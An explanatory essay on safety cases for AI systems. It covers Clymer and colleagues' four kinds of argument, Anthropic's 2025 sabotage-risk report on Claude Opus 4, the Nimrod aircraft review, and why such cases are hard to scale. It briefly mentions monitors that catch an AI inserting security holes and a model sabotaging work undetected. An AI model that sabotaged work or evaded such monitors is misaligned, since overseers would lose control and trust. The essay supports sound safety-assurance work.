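Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone could prove it safe. One way to decide is to use a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have used safety cases for decades.

The argument breaks a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. For an AI that writes code inside a company, the main claim might be that it will not cause serious damage there. One smaller claim could be that the AI has no access to the company's payment systems, with a network test as evidence. Another could be that a monitor would notice an attempt to insert a security hole, with the results of staged attempts as evidence. A critic can dispute any of the claims, or question whether the smaller ones together establish the main one.

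*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that a credible AI adviser has judged it safe. The first argument stops working as capabilities grow. Proof fits most easily into the second, since a theorem about a filter or a barrier can support one of the claims. The third, which a Friendly AI would need most, depends on training and audits.

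Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 is close to a safety case. It argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complicated sabotage without being detected. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. No proof supported this conclusion, and readers had to judge how much to trust each piece of evidence.

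Safety cases can go wrong when the people who write them already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its recent safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found the case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. An AI company that has released many models without a disaster could easily make the same mistake.

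Each safety case also covers only one system in one setting. Developers produce few enough major models that people can examine a new argument for each. But if every argument had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of 50 was wrong would be about 39%. An AI that changed itself a billion times would also need an automatic way to decide which arguments to accept, because it could not wait for people to read them all. Proof checkers do this for formal arguments, but nobody has a comparably reliable program for the mixture of test results and expert judgement in a safety case.
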